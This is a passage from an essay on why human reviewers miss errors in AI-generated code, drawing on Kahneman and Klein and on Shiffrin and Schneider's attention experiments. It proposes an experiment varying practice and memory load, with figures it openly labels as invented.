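Experienced code reviewers might face a similar reversal with AI output. Careful comments and consistent names may suggest that a human author took care with the code, but a model can produce them whether or not the code is correct. This is a guess. Researchers could test it by measuring how well each cue predicts errors in human-written and AI-generated code.

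In some environments, people also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and he infected them because he didn't wash his hands in between. A reviewer can also act on a hunch in a way that seems to confirm it, though with less dramatic results. If a reviewer believes that most errors are in long functions, and so reads those closely and skims the short ones, most of the errors they find will be in long functions, even if the short ones contain just as many.

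Expertise can also be patchy, which Kahneman and Klein call *fractionated expertise*. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at recognising signs of fraud. A programmer may likewise have excellent instincts about crashes and poor ones about whether a model has understood the request, because crashes give immediate feedback. The programmer can't tell which instincts are reliable by how confident they feel. According to Kahneman and Klein, people often feel confident because the information they have fits together, even if it is poor information, and a fluent AI answer nearly always fits together.

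They also note that algorithms do better than people in very predictable conditions, where people fail mainly through lapses of attention. Signs that always mean an error create such conditions, and a compiler or spelling checker can catch many of them without getting tired or overloaded. Practice could therefore help reviewers most with errors that software can often catch for them. The errors left for people more often require a comparison or a fact from elsewhere. People may still need to watch for some dependable signs, though, since the nurses used dependable cues that nobody had yet written down or programmed.

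### When the reviewer sets the pace

The search experiments measured what people could detect in a fraction of a second. When people gave one item their full attention, Schneider often found little difference between well-practised consistent search and poorly practised varied search, sometimes only 5 percentage points in detection rate or 15 milliseconds in response time. A reviewer who sets their own pace can, in principle, give each line that kind of attention, so a heavier load might make the review longer without making it worse.

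Memory load would make the review worse if the reviewer had a deadline or kept to the usual pace. This condition matters for the attention account because the same load could slow one team down and lead another to make errors.

### When a new model arrives

A company can replace the model behind a coding assistant while its reviewers stay the same. If the new model makes different mistakes, some of the signs reviewers have learned to look for will no longer indicate errors. For example, function names that looked invented may always have been invented by the old model, but the new model may take such a name from a real library released last month.

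A model update that changes the signs of error resembles the experiments in which Shiffrin and Schneider swapped targets and distractors, and practised people did worse than beginners. If reviewers' habits work the same way, long experience with the old model could be a handicap after such an update. Reviewers would keep noticing the old signs and miss new ones that they had learned to ignore.

The comparison is only a hypothesis. An update rarely reverses the meaning of every sign. Most old signs will probably stay valid or become rarer, which should do less harm than a complete swap. Reviewers will also rarely have had as much practice as the experiments' participants. If a new model arrived every 120 working days, the reviewer in the earlier calculation would meet a given error at most 96 times before the next change. That may be enough to form a habit, but it is far fewer than the thousands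 of trials that came before the swaps.

Researchers could compare experienced reviewers with newcomers just before and just after a model update, using planted errors of both old and new types. If the hypothesis is right, the experienced reviewers will catch no more of the new types than the newcomers after the update, or even fewer. If they merely need time to learn how often the new model fails, they should do no worse than the newcomers. Labelling each output with the model that wrote it might help reviewers, since some of Schneider's participants learned to treat a letter differently depending on what surrounded it.

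### A direct test

Researchers do not appear to have tested the attention account on people reviewing AI output in a single experiment that varies practice, workload and how consistently a sign indicates an error. Such an experiment could use short AI-written functions, each with a specification. Programmers would first practise finding certain types of error, with feedback after every function. Some types would have a sign that always indicated an error, while others would have a sign that indicated an error only under some specifications.

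In the test, the programmers would review new functions containing both practised and unpractised types. They would review half of the functions while remembering eight digits and the other half with nothing to remember. The share of faulty functions and what the programmers knew about the model's record would stay the same throughout. Different programmers would practise different types, so that an easy type would not always be a practised one.

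The main outcome would be d'. Errors with consistent signs will probably be easier to find even without practice, just as Chow's round letters stood out among angular ones. A simple comparison of consistent with varied signs would therefore prove little. The useful measure is how much d' falls when people also have to remember the digits. These invented figures show the pattern that the attention account predicts:

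| Type of error | d' without digits | d' with digits | Cost of load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised, consistent sign | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Unpractised, consistent sign | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Practised, varied sign | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Unpractised, varied sign | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Practice reduces the cost of load by 0.5 for consistent signs and not at all for varied ones. That difference is the *interaction* the experiment is looking for. The other accounts of missed errors predict different results:

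| Explanation for missed errors | Expected effect of the digits |
|---|---|
| Too much trust in the AI | d' falls by a similar amount for every type, because busy people skip more |
| Too little knowledge | Little change; people miss unpractised types with or without the digits |
| Output that looks right | Little change; people miss errors without a visible sign, however much they have practised |

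Trust and attention would be the hardest to separate, because a person who skips part of a function misses familiar and unfamiliar errors alike, which also lowers d'. Eye tracking would show which lines people had read. The experimenters would need to fix or record the time per function, since people might otherwise make up for the load by reading more slowly. They should also check that the digits add to the load, for example with a detection-response task. In this task, people press a button whenever a small signal appears, and slower presses indicate a higher load. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* cites research on this method and on cases where people's ratings of workload don't match their performance.

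Training should continue after accuracy levels off. In one of Schneider's experiments, people reached their best accuracy after about two sessions when the search was their only task, but kept improving for eight sessions when it was a secondary task. People also needed an hour or two to get used to each new pair of tasks. Without that time, the test would partly measure how awkward it is to review code while remembering digits.

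Each programmer in the experiment would spend nearly 11 hours reviewing code, plus training, if each function took a minute. They would review 40 faulty and 40 correct functions in each of the eight conditions, or 640 in total. If people typically caught 80% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct functions, the researchers would need about 31 programmers for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.5. They would need more if load affected some programmers much more than others. The studies of code review and AI output recruited groups at least this large, but seldom asked anyone for more than a few hours.
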